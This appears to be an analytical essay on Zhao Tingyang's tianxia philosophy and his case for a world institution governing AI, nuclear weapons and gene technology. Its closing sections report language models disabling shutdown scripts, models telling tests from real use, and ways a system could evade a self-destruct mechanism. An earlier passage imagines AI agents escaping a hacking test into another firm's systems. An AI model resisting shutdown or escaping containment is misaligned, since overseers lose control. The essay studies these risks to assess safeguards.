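# Tianxia arguments for a world institution to govern AI and other technologies that threaten humanity

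## What tianxia theory says, and who applies it to technology

Tianxia (天下, "all under heaven") is an ancient Chinese term for the world and for a political order that includes all of it. The historian Peter Zarrow notes in his review *All under Heaven* (2025) that the term occurs on bronzes of the Zhou dynasty, which came to power about three thousand years ago, and in early classics such as the *Analects* of Confucius. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has rebuilt it as a theory of world order. In his version, politics starts from the world rather than the state, no people is excluded, and a world institution has authority over the existing states without abolishing them. *Tingyang Zhao*, a short biography from the Berggruen Institute, presents the theory as an alternative to both Kant's plan for perpetual peace and Samuel Huntington's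 "clash of civilizations". Zhao has since extended the theory to technology, arguing that advanced AI could endanger humanity as a whole and that only such a world institution could keep a danger of this kind in check.

### From the Zhou dynasty to a theory of world order

Zhao (2008), in *A Political Philosophy of World*, puts the Zhou tribe at under 70,000 people when it overthrew the Shang, who numbered more than a million, in a land of about a thousand tribes. The Zhou were too few to hold the other tribes by force, so their leaders looked for an order that the others would want to keep. They set up a network of states under a central government that kept the common laws, judged disputes between states and managed shared resources such as the great rivers. Each state ran its own economy and customs, and people could move freely between states. The centre had six army divisions against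 three for a large state, so it could lead the states without dominating them, and revolt remained a real threat to an oppressive king. This limited power also brought the system down, because the centre could not cope with ambitious member states. The system ended in 221 BCE, when the ruler of Qin annexed his rivals and founded a centralised empire. Zhao (2008) concedes in *天下体系的一个简要表述* ("A brief statement of the tianxia system") that tianxia then survived mainly as a political and moral symbol.

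Historians and other philosophers dispute much of this picture. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a discussion at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019. In it, Sun Xiangchen of Fudan University argued that the sources are too thin to reconstruct a tianxia age and that the period which might qualify lasted only 275 years. Zarrow regards tianxia, historically, as an instrument of power that made empire look legitimate. Zhao answered in Berlin that the concept was the Zhou's but the theory is his own invention, so what happened under the Zhou matters little to it. The reply is fair, but if the history does not matter, Zhao cannot also offer centuries of Zhou peace as evidence that such an order works.

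Zhao took more than a decade to rebuild the idea. In *Система «Тянься» для будущего мира и мира в будущем* ("The Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future"), an interview with a Russian journal, Zhao (2024) calls his 2005 book, *The Tianxia System*, an introduction that grew out of an article of 2000. The complete theory came in a second book in 2016, which Joseph Harroff translated into English in 2021 as *All under Heaven*. That book founded the theory on what Zhao calls an "ontology of coexistence", which holds that nothing except God can exist alone, so any existence presupposes coexistence. It also defined politics as the art of turning hostility into hospitality, which makes war the failure of politics rather than its continuation, as Clausewitz thought.

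Zhao also says in the interview that he removed the hierarchy and the single ruler from the ancient idea, leaving a network with no single centre. But Zhao (2006), in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia,天下)*, still called tianxia the ideal of a perfect empire, by which he meant a world under a commonly agreed institution, not the rule of a superpower.

The theory is not Chinese state policy. Zhao calls it political philosophy, not a strategy or a form of diplomacy, and says that the conditions for a tianxia system do not exist today. Zarrow finds that the accusation of providing cover for Chinese expansion is fair for some other writing on tianxia but not for Zhao's.

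### Three senses of "world"

In the 2006 article, Zhao's concept of tianxia combines three senses of "world". The physical world is the earth. The psychological world is the "people's hearts" (*minxin*), roughly what people everywhere accept as good for them. The political world is an institution that keeps order for all. A conqueror who seized every country would have only the physical world.

By this measure, today's planet is what Zhao calls a "non-world", because it has the land but lacks both a world institution and the general support that would sustain one. He thinks the problem is a failed world, in which no state can count on succeeding, rather than the failed states that diplomats worry about. The United Nations does not serve as the missing institution because it is a place where governments bargain over national interests, "an agora without a polis" (a public square with no city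 around it).

Part of this is true by definition. If a world must have a world institution to count as a world, then the present one is a "non-world" whatever its condition, and calling it that does not establish that people need such an institution. The case for one depends mainly on the harm its absence does. The three senses do provide a standard for judging any proposal. On Zhao's terms, an institution that had the power to govern but lacked the people's hearts would be as incomplete as the present arrangement.

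The institution would hold what Zhao calls world sovereignty, meaning final authority over matters that affect the whole world. States would keep national sovereignty over all other matters.

### The three constitutional concepts

The theory is based on three ideas, which Zhao calls "constitutional" because he wants a future world system to rest on them. He states them most concisely in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024), an interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi.

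The first is the internalisation of the world, which means bringing all peoples and states into one shared system so that no one can push harm onto outsiders. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision a negative externality, as when a factory pollutes a river that villages downstream rely on. Zhao thinks a system that includes everyone would have no such externalities, and he compares its members to passengers on Noah's Ark. But the factory and the villages usually belong to the same country already, and that doesn't prevent the pollution. Common membership gives the villages someone to complain to, but whether the harm stops depends on the rules. In Berlin, the political theorist Luise Müller made the related point that many liberal philosophers would accept some version of Zhao's principle that nobody is outside, and that the pressing question is the terms on which people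 are included.

The second concept, relational rationality, means putting reducing mutual hostility before pursuing exclusive gain. Zhao contrasts it with individual rationality, in which each party maximises its own interest, and he illustrated the difference to the Berlin audience with simple sums. Individual rationality can end in 1 + 1 = 2, a fair division, which he thinks almost never happens. It can also end in 1 − 1 = 0, mutual ruin, or in 2 + 0 = 2, where the winner takes all. Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3, because trust makes it easier to deal with one another and creates opportunities that neither side had alone. His everyday examples included Chinese villagers who built each other's houses without pay.

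Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at Kassel, doubted that a second kind of rationality is needed for this, because a selfish person who wants others to cooperate already has good reason to keep basic rules, an idea known as constrained maximisation. Zhao replied by appealing to the benefits of trust, which a clever egoist could also see. The real difference seems to be that Zhao wants the parties to put security against mutual destruction first, however much one of them could gain by breaking the peace, while an egoist would keep the peace only as long as it was to his advantage. Zhao does not expect altruism to bring this about, since he thinks altruists are too rare to sustain a social order.

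The third concept is Confucian improvement, a change in which anyone gains if and only if everyone gains. Zhao derives it from a saying of Confucius, which he translates as a rule that one establishes oneself if and only if one lets others be established. The usual standard in economics is weaker. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Suppose that three regions consider three possible rules, with these gains and losses (the numbers are only an illustration):

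| Rule | Region A | Region B | Region C | Total | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | +2 | −1 | +5 | Raises the total, but C loses |
| Second | +4 | +2 | 0 | +6 | Pareto improvement |
| Third | +4 | +2 | +1 | +7 | Confucian improvement |

A government that looked only at totals would accept any of the three rules. Pareto's standard excludes the first, and Zhao's also excludes the second, because C gains nothing while the others gain. The first rule would pass Zhao's test if A compensated C with two of its four units, since everyone would then gain (+2, +2, +1), although the total would still be only five. Economists also use a looser standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers, whereas Zhao's test requires that C actually gain.

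The test ignores the size of the gains, so (+40, +2, +1) passes as easily as the third rule. Zhao concedes some of the test's limits. He told Pfannkuche that Confucian improvement could not produce a perfectly just or equal society, and claimed only that it is better than the alternatives. A harder problem is what to measure gains against. When Müller asked what counts as an advantage, and compared with what, Zhao gave a general argument for coexistence and named no baseline. The baseline matters a great deal for dangerous technology, because a region that must stop a risky project loses compared with the profits it expected but gains compared with the catastrophe it avoided.

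The three concepts are meant to produce what is usually translated as "harmony", a word that Zhao finds misleading. In the Hanafi interview he prefers "compatibility", which he explains through Leibniz's term "compossibility", the ability of things to exist together. To show that the distinction between harmony and sameness is old in China, Zhao retells a debate from about 530 BCE in which a minister tells his duke that a good soup needs different ingredients and that nobody would enjoy water seasoned with more water. Tianxia would therefore be a shared system and not a community, because a community needs common beliefs and Zhao does not expect the world ever to have them. He does ask for one common ethical rule, a rewritten Golden Rule: never do to others what *they* would not want you to do to them.

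### When Zhao turned to technology

None of these concepts came out of worries about AI. In the 2006 article, technology appears with globalisation as a force that weakens the nation-state, and in *A Political Philosophy of World* Zhao argues from international conflict, American dominance and the weakness of the United Nations. According to Zarrow, Zhao's 2016 book expects the spread of technology and information to erode the dominant states' advantages, but also warns that new technologies could support a worse despotism than any before or bring about a world apocalypse. Zarrow adds that Zhao gives more space to the dangers than to the hopes.

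Zhao wrote a long essay on AI, which Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, presented in translation in his newsletter ChinAI under the heading *The Bostrom of China?* (Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence). By Ding's summary, Zhao discusses four near-term worries: the choices that self-driving cars must make, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons. He then treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence and sets out conditions for safety. Energy must be practically unlimited, so that humans and machines need not compete for it. An AI system must carry a kind of self-destruction device that goes off if the system tries to alter its own programming. And the world needs a new kind of politics, the tianxia system. Zhao does not present this world institution as sufficient without the other conditions.

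At the Berlin discussion in 2019, he said that today's technical conditions no longer suit a system of nation-states, and he listed technology among the global problems, along with the economy, climate and civilisation. But neither of his two reasons for reviving tianxia concerned technology. He said that Kant's peace works only among states with similar values and institutions, and that international politics has never resolved a deep conflict.

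Zhao's strongest statement on this is in his 2022 book on AI. According to Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, the second chapter moves from self-destruct mechanisms to politics, arguing that the world needs a new political form to control capital and power, and that only a tianxia system can manage the risks of technology. Zhou describes the system's main use as global authority to limit high-risk behaviour, and hopes this would hold in practice as well as in theory. The claim that only a tianxia system can manage these risks goes much further than anything in the Berlin remarks, because it rules out treaties, national laws and agreements among a few leading powers.

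Zhao is milder in the later interviews. He told Hanafi in August 2023 that a new tianxia would "hopefully" solve global problems, listing technological risks first, then finance, climate change, pandemics and clashes of civilisations. He also imagined a very advanced AI as an aid to human judgement. In the 2024 interview he said that relations between humans and AI are among the issues that will matter more than regional power struggles. He also said that a tianxia system must wait for AI to develop and for new sources of energy such as controlled fusion. Technology is then both a reason for the institution and a condition of its existence, which is a problem if the danger arrives before the institution can.

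The theory was complete before Zhao applied it to AI, so someone can accept his older case against a world of competing states without sharing his fears about superintelligence. Someone who does share those fears might still want a world authority built on quite different principles.

### Other tianxia thinkers

The demand for a world institution to govern dangerous technology is Zhao's own, and the wider revival of tianxia does not depend on it. In Berlin the philosopher Roger Ames read tianxia as an ecological view of international relations, in which the ties between countries come before the countries themselves, and asked what a European version might look like. Sun worried that the ideal had served despotism in practice. Neither discussed technology in his contribution. Kang Youwei, a reformer who wrote his *Book of Great Unity* around the turn of the twentieth century, wanted to abolish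 states. Zarrow finds his one-world scheme close to Zhao's in many ways, but its purpose was to remove the boundaries of class, race, gender and nation.

In *Free Discussions on the New Tianxia Doctrine* (2018), by Zhao, Xu Zhangrun and colleagues, the editors of a Chinese journal asked several scholars what part modern technological systems would play in a "new tianxia-ism". Xu Zhangrun is a different person from Xu Jilin, who edited a 2015 volume on new tianxia-ism with Liu Qing. Zarrow describes that volume as an attempt to steer the revival of tianxia and Confucianism towards tolerance and universalism. That aim does not commit Xu Jilin to any particular view on who should control technology. He should not be credited with Zhao's proposal unless his own writings support it, and the same is true of Bai Tongdong and Gan Chunsong, two other Chinese philosophers of tianxia.

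## Why competing states are said to be unable to govern these technologies

Zhao's case for putting dangerous technologies under a world institution depends on scale: the dangers are as large as the world, and no existing authority is. He makes the case in remarks spread over several works, and one step is missing. With that step filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. A catastrophe from one of these technologies would reach everyone, including people who had no part in causing it. (Zhao)
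2. No state can contain such a danger alone. (Zhao)
3. International bodies have no power above the states that belong to them. (Zhao)
4. Rivalry punishes restraint, so a state that holds back loses to states that do not. (Supplied to complete the argument)
5. A problem of world scale needs an authority of the same scale. (Zhao)

The conclusion is that a world institution should have world sovereignty over such technologies.

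Most of this argument comes from one answer Zhao gave in Berlin to Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at Dortmund. As Zhao and colleagues record, he said that nobody can effectively control a world-scale problem at the local level. His examples were nuclear weapons, climate change, global economic crises, and advanced technologies such as AI and genetic engineering. He added that the United Nations is not a higher system, because its power does not exceed that of nation-states, and that the new challenges need a world system of equal scale. His examples imply that the harm is universal. Ding, summarizing Zhao's AI essay, says this explicitly about superintelligence, which Zhao regards as an existential risk.

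In two places, Zhao comes close to claiming that a state loses by restraining a dangerous technology, but he does not state this in either. In *A Political Philosophy of World*, he argues that the most developed countries promote their own interests as universal values, that weaker ones resist in the name of pluralism, and that the result is a bad Nash equilibrium, which no party can improve by changing its own conduct alone. In Berlin, he hoped that Confucian improvement might avoid the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, two standard models of how individually sensible choices can produce a bad result for all. The argument needs the claim that states lose by restraint, because otherwise each state could hold back by itself and there would be little need for a world authority.

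### Harm that reaches everyone

Climate change fits the first premise best, because greenhouse gases from any country mix through the whole atmosphere, although the damage falls very unevenly. Nuclear weapons fit it only in the case of a large war. A single bomb can destroy a city, but a large war would harm almost everyone by reducing the food supply. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could cool the climate enough to starve more than five billion people. Gene technology also fits only in some cases, since a newly engineered virus could spread to every country but a failed gene therapy harms just the patients who receive it.

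People also disagree about what the danger from AI is. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that nuclear weapons have a blast yield and fallout, and climate change has indicators that scientists can measure, but nobody can convince everyone that any one risk from AI is the greatest, whether mass unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else. In Dong's account, governments therefore choose definitions that suit them. The United States stresses existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, where it can draw on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

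Dong goes too far in saying flatly that AI risk is "constructed", and she adds that this does not mean denying reality. But the disagreement limits what the premise can support. The premise holds for particular events, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop, but not for whole technologies. An authority that relied on it would have a claim over those events and whatever leads to them, but no obvious claim over hiring software or crop genetics.

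### What one state can contain

Zhao had a general reason for the second premise before he applied it to technology. He quotes Lü Buwei, a chief minister of Qin in the third century BCE, who wrote that no state could be safe in a disordered world, and infers that no country can have order inside its borders without order outside them. This is too strong as a general rule about politics, because Switzerland and Sweden stayed orderly through the Second World War. The claim is much more plausible for dangers that cross borders freely. China, the largest emitter, produces roughly a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so most emissions would continue even if China stopped completely. A government cannot prevent a war between two other countries by scrapping its own nuclear weapons. Closing a border may slow a virus but will rarely keep it out for good.

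AI is harder to fit into this argument because its leading developers are companies. In Berlin, Neuhäuser pointed out that more than two-thirds of the world's 200 largest economic entities are companies, and that Zhao's book criticises the rise of technological power without mentioning them. Zhao conceded that he had done little research on companies. This gap matters because a government can order a developer on its own territory to stop without a world institution, but it cannot give that order to a developer abroad. If a country's own companies create the danger, its failure to contain them may be due to a lack of will.

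An imagined case shows how far the premise holds for AI. Suppose a company tests the hacking abilities of its AI agents, and a mistake in the set-up lets them out of the test and into the systems of a company in another country. The first company has failed to contain its own system, and the harm, though small in scale, has reached a company that had no part in the test.

Stricter rules in the first country might have prevented the breach, so that failure would not show that states are unable to contain AI. But the second country's government can only defend its networks and press the first government to act, however strict its own rules are. The two governments might still settle the matter by agreement, so the case would not show that international bodies are powerless.

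### Bodies without power over states

Zhao grants that dialogue at the United Nations has reduced the number of wars, but thinks it has not reduced conflict, because one party can fully understand another and still not accept what it wants. He adds that a superpower can easily disregard the United Nations. He also draws on the ancient philosopher Mozi for the view that good states do not necessarily make a peaceful world.

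The third premise is true of the strongest states but less true of the others. The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member, and it has imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes. But the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain all have nuclear weapons and can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot limit the largest arsenals unless their owners agree. The 2015 Paris Agreement leaves each government to set its own climate target. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining it.

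No international body can overrule the governments under which the leading AI developers work. Kettemann (2026) observes in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world* that governments increasingly speak of "AI sovereignty" with the seriousness they once reserved for territorial integrity. That makes them less likely to give up any of that sovereignty.

The European Union is a partial exception. Its members have accepted a court whose rulings take precedence over national law in the fields they have handed to the Union. In Berlin, Zhao compared the EU, with reservations, to the loose leagues of small states that existed before the Zhou system. But the EU shows that states can create binding authority over some of their affairs without creating a world sovereign. The choice between a powerless UN and a tianxia system leaves out this possibility.

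### Whether rivalry punishes restraint

Rousseau's stag hunt, which Luise Müller raised in Berlin, helps test Zhao's unstated premise. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only together. A hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if the others chase hares. But if everyone is sure the others will stay, nobody gains by leaving, because a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. The prisoner's dilemma is harsher because each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

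A state that holds back can lose out to its rivals in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but the two games need different remedies. Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, which inspection and open communication might provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, there has to be a penalty that deters cheating. A race to build dangerous AI resembles the stag hunt if every government believes that an uncontrolled system would ruin whoever built it, and the prisoner's dilemma if governments believe that the winner would dominate the rest.

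Qi Haotian (2025), a political scientist at Peking University, proposes in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") that relations between AI powers depend on how serious a risk is and how easily they can identify it. Where a risk is serious and easy to identify, he expects even rivals that distrust each other to cooperate on preventing accidents. Where it is serious but hard to identify, as with AI in military command and decision-making, he expects an arms race, because each side doubts the other's intentions and ability to manage the risk. By this theory, restraint does not always put a state at a disadvantage, and better evidence about a danger could turn a race into limited cooperation. Dong's account suggests that this might be difficult for AI because governments compete over how to define the danger.

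The historical record is mixed. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and did not suffer for it. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and Russia later invaded, although Ukraine had never fully controlled the weapons. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers largely respected it until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar the following year. A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit, but cheap solar power has lowered that cost.

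Zhao considers a strategy bad if it backfires once everyone imitates it. A race in which every state cuts corners on safety clearly fails this test. But a government that expects its rivals to race regardless can agree that racing is a bad strategy and still think it would be worse off if it stopped. So the fourth premise has to be a claim about incentives and cannot rest on Zhao's test alone.

Zhao expects the spread of knowledge to erode the dominant states' advantages, and Zarrow reports that he therefore predicts competition will become increasingly pointless. If so, fewer states might want to race, because winning would bring a smaller reward. But the spread of knowledge would also give more people access to technology that could cause a disaster.

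### The weakest link, total effort and the single best effort

A problem that harms every country doesn't always need every country's help to solve. Global public goods are benefits that no country can exclude others from, and in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) the economist Scott Barrett classifies them by whose effort they depend on. Some depend on a single best effort. If an asteroid were heading for the earth, one country with a good enough rocket could save everyone. Others depend on the total effort, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Others depend on the weakest link, as with eliminating a disease, which survives if even one country fails to eliminate it.

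The technologies on Zhao's list involve more than one of these:

| Technology | Single best effort | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Finding a method that makes advanced systems safe | Reducing the number of risky projects | Preventing any developer from releasing an uncontrollable system |
| Nuclear weapons | Inventing better ways to detect secret tests | Reducing the world's stock of warheads | Keeping bomb material away from terrorists |
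| Gene technology | Developing a vaccine | Monitoring outbreaks | Preventing the release of an engineered virus |
| Climate change | Inventing cheap clean energy | Cutting emissions | Little |

A problem that a single best effort can solve requires money, a capable country, and perhaps an agreement to share the result, but not authority over everyone. The case for a universal authority is strongest where one outsider can undo everybody else's work, and people often describe advanced AI this way.

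A simple calculation shows how much difference an outsider makes. Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten get through the year safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. That leaves a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. Now suppose that a safety rule reduces a developer's yearly chance to 0.1%. The figures are illustrative and do not estimate the real danger:

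| Who follows the rule | Yearly chance, independent failures | Chance over ten years, independent failures | Yearly chance, failures with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| Nine developers | 1.9% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| All ten | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

If failures are independent, an agreement among nine developers reduces the danger about nine-tenths as much as an agreement among all ten would. The outsider then causes slightly more than half of the remaining danger, which is a good reason to bring it in but doesn't justify dismissing the partial agreement. The partial agreement could backfire if risky work moved to the outsider. In this example, the outsider's chance of failure would have to rise from 1% to about 8.7% a year to cancel the agreement's benefit.

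In the last column, failures are no longer independent. The same hidden flaw causes every failure, so whenever a careful developer fails, the careless one does too. The agreement among nine then does nothing to reduce the danger, because the outsider alone determines it. This is a pure weakest-link problem, and it is the best support for Zhao's demand for universal inclusion. Whether AI resembles this case depends on how AI systems fail, which nobody can determine from the size of the possible harm.

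### Treaties that worked without a world sovereign

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the hardest case for Zhao's argument. Losing the ozone layer would have harmed people everywhere, and no country could have prevented it alone. Under the protocol, states phased out almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. According to a review of *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* in the Asian Review of Books, Zhao wants a system in which the benefits of joining outweigh those of staying outside. The protocol met that condition while leaving sovereignty with the states.

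The Montreal Protocol also coped with cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A defender of Zhao can reply that the ozone problem was unusually easy because a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes soon became available, and the gases left traces in the air. By contrast, developers can copy AI software cheaply, and a dangerous system may leave no such trace before it does harm.

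Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, and governments solved it during the Cold War. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The WHO could not order any state to take part, but the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign, and the countries where the disease persisted needed vaccine, money and staff more than coercion. An AI developer outside an agreement, by contrast, may have plenty of money and not want to stop. Even with smallpox, the rivals cooperated on eradication because their interests coincided, but the Soviet Union also secretly prepared the virus as a weapon because it saw a military advantage.

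The nuclear record supports neither side completely. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and the world has far fewer warheads than the roughly 70,000 it had in the mid-1980s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American security guarantees to allies helped. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it and built a bomb, and the five original nuclear powers have kept their weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though the world came close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Pfannkuche noted in Berlin that Zhao's own book allows for a stable balance between rivals who don't trust each other, once each has used up its clever moves. Nuclear deterrence may be such a balance. But a balance that allows repeated near misses is not good enough for a technology whose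 first serious accident could destroy humanity.

### The missing premise

These cases show that the failure of states acting alone does not prove that the world needs a sovereign. States can also act together by treaty, and treaties have sometimes changed their incentives. To reach his conclusion, Zhao must also assume that no agreement among sovereign states could control these particular dangers well enough and soon enough, and that a world institution would do better. In the example of the ten developers, someone must still reduce the risk the tenth creates, even if it is called an insider. The Zhou centre included its whole known world but still could not restrain its ambitious member states.

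AI gives some support to the further premise because it is easy to copy and potentially very profitable, and the world may be unable to recover from a mistake with it. The same features would also make it hard for a world institution to control. Contrary to Zhao, Dong concludes that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers competition and mutual learning among several models of governance. That approach suits dangers from which the world can recover, but works poorly in the weakest-link case because if one country's model fails, others may suffer too.

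The choice between a treaty and a world sovereign therefore depends on whether payments, trade penalties and inspection could bring in the last unwilling developer, and whether a sovereign could do so if those measures failed. When Müller asked how cooperation would arise and remain stable, Zhao answered that he did not have the wisdom to offer a practical strategy. Zhao compares tianxia with the United Nations, but the Montreal Protocol would be a harder test of his argument.

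## What superintelligence adds to the argument

If one uncontrolled AI system could end human life, a treaty might still fail even if every developer but one joined it. Superintelligence is therefore Zhao's clearest case of a danger in which a single developer who refuses to join can decide the outcome for everyone. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses humans in general ability. Zhao's term, which Zhou translates as "Super Artificial Intelligence", also requires self-consciousness, and the most disputed parts of his account follow from that requirement.

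### Near-term worries and the long-term one

The near-term worries in Zhao's AI essay give little reason to create a world institution. He does not expect mass unemployment to be a major problem, because industrialisation, automation and the internet also destroyed jobs and the unemployment eventually passed. Ding notes that Zhao separates the self-driving car's dilemma from the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Governments already license cars and pay unemployment benefits without a higher authority. AI weapons are a better reason for a world institution, since a country that gives them up may face an enemy that has not, but the same is true of older weapons.

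Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that the long-term danger to human existence comes from machines becoming self-conscious, not from their being more capable than people. Every machine is better than people at what it was built for. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, can beat any human player and threatens nobody, and Zhao would regard even a robot that could do many jobs as a new source of labour. He considers humans the most dangerous creatures on earth because they have free will and self-awareness, and thinks a more powerful machine with both would be worse. He contrasts the makers of a superintelligence, who would be weaker than what they had made, with the God of the creation story, who could safely make beings with free will because he remained infinitely stronger than they were.

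### From Turing machine to "super Turing machine"

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a computer, follows fixed rules one step at a time. Zhao thinks that present AI is still a machine of this kind, which calculates within rules that people gave it and has no self. He says that it can work out the ten-thousandth digit of pi, but will calculate for ever if asked for the last one. People cannot find a last digit either, but they can see that the question cannot be answered and drop it, and they can invent new rules when the ones they have do not help.

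Zhao fears a "super Turing machine" that could reflect on its own system and so work out how to remake it. A natural language can be used to describe and revise itself, as when English speakers write a dictionary or a grammar of English in English. If an AI invented a universal language of equal power, Zhou reports, it could use that language to reinterpret and rebuild every other program. It could then change its own programming and the norms of society to suit its needs. Humans would survive only if those needs happened to allow it, a prospect that Zhao calls "de-existence".

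Zhao doubts that this would happen by itself. He distinguishes a technological upgrade, which improves what a thing does, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a higher kind of being. Many viruses and fish have evolved close to perfection without becoming anything higher. He also appeals to Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In Zhao's reading, a mathematical system does not reflect on itself until somebody like Gödel forces it to, and a Turing machine would likewise need scientists to give it that capacity. If superintelligence could arise only from a deliberate decision to build a self, an authority would have to watch the few people able to make that decision. But if the dangerous abilities can emerge unplanned from ordinary training, it would have to watch everyone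 who trains a large model.

The mathematics does not support the reassuring version, because a machine does not need a self to rewrite its rules. Gödel coded statements about proofs as numbers, so that arithmetic could express a sentence about its own provability. A mechanical procedure can construct that sentence without a conscious being inside the system. Computers similarly store programs as data, and programmers have long written software that inspects or changes its own code. Such software is still a Turing machine, whereas computer scientists use "super-Turing" for a hypothetical device that could compute what no Turing machine can.

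Zhao's examples have also aged, since he published them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Today's chatbots answer that pi has no last digit. Zhao allowed that people might supply such answers in advance, and chatbots did learn from human writing, but even a simple program can abandon an endless calculation if a programmer gives it a time limit. He also wrote that no machine had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He took the test seriously because he thinks command of language amounts to a capacity for self-awareness. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and with a language model. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Zhao could reply that five minutes of chat is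 too easy a test. But few people would conclude from the result that GPT-4.5 has a self, which suggests that conversation is a poor way to find out whether a machine has one.

### The three safety conditions

Each of Zhao's three safety conditions addresses a different cause of disaster. Unlimited energy would remove a motive for conflict, the self-destruct mechanism would stop a system that can reflect on itself from rewriting itself, and the tianxia system would restrain the people who build and own the machines.

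Energy is the weakest of the three. A machine might also need land, metals or chips, and its demand for energy could outgrow even a supply that looks unlimited. If demand doubled every year, it would use up a thousandfold surplus in about ten years. Cheap energy would also remove one of the limits on how many large AI systems anyone can run, so it could bring the danger closer. And if a machine were in conflict with people because they might switch it off, more energy would not resolve that conflict.

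The political condition follows from a weakness in the technical ones. Companies seeking profit and states seeking advantage both have reasons to leave out a device that could destroy an expensive system. Zhao says that individual rationality does not add up to collective rationality. He is writing about persons, but the point applies equally to companies and governments.

A seat belt protects its wearer whatever other drivers do, but one developer's self-destruct mechanism does nothing to stop another developer's machine. If one developer may omit this safeguard, the other developers' safeguards are still useful where they would prevent separate disasters. But as in the earlier example of the ten developers, they protect almost nobody if the danger depends only on the developer who omits it.

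If somebody built a safe superintelligence first, it might be able to detect and stop dangerous ones without a universal authority. Solving the problem would then depend on a single best effort. But whoever controlled that system would have power over every country, though none had chosen them. Zhao's theory is largely meant to prevent this kind of domination, so he has good reason to reject the solution even if it would work.

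### Whether the mechanism would work

A universal rule requiring self-destruct mechanisms would be useful only if the mechanisms worked, and one difficulty is deciding what should trigger them. Developers constantly train their systems further and correct faults, so a mechanism would have to distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones. A system could avoid triggering it by persuading an engineer to make the change, or by writing a new program without the safeguard instead of changing its own.

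Research in 2025 and 2026 gives more reasons for doubt. In experiments published in 2025, some language models disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of simple tasks, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Other researchers found that clearer instructions made this much rarer, so the experiments may show confusion about priorities more than a wish to survive. Even so, a mechanism that works only when the instructions are perfectly clear isn't reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. A mechanism that passed every test might therefore fail outside the laboratory. When developers have released models for anyone to download, users have repeatedly removed the built-in safeguards with a modest amount of extra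 training.

Even a very good mechanism might not be good enough. If it stops 99.9% of attempts to get round it, and a system makes a thousand independent attempts across its many copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are invented, and a real system might get only one attempt before its operators noticed. But a superintelligence would also learn from its failures, so treating its attempts as independent understates the chance that one succeeds.

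Another problem is who could set the mechanism off. A hospital or power company that depended on the system would hesitate to destroy it over what might be a false alarm. A government would be reluctant to install the mechanism in its most valuable machines if a rival might learn to trigger it. Rival states would need to trust whoever designed and inspected the mechanism, so this safeguard requires some of the political trust that Zhao hopes tianxia would create.

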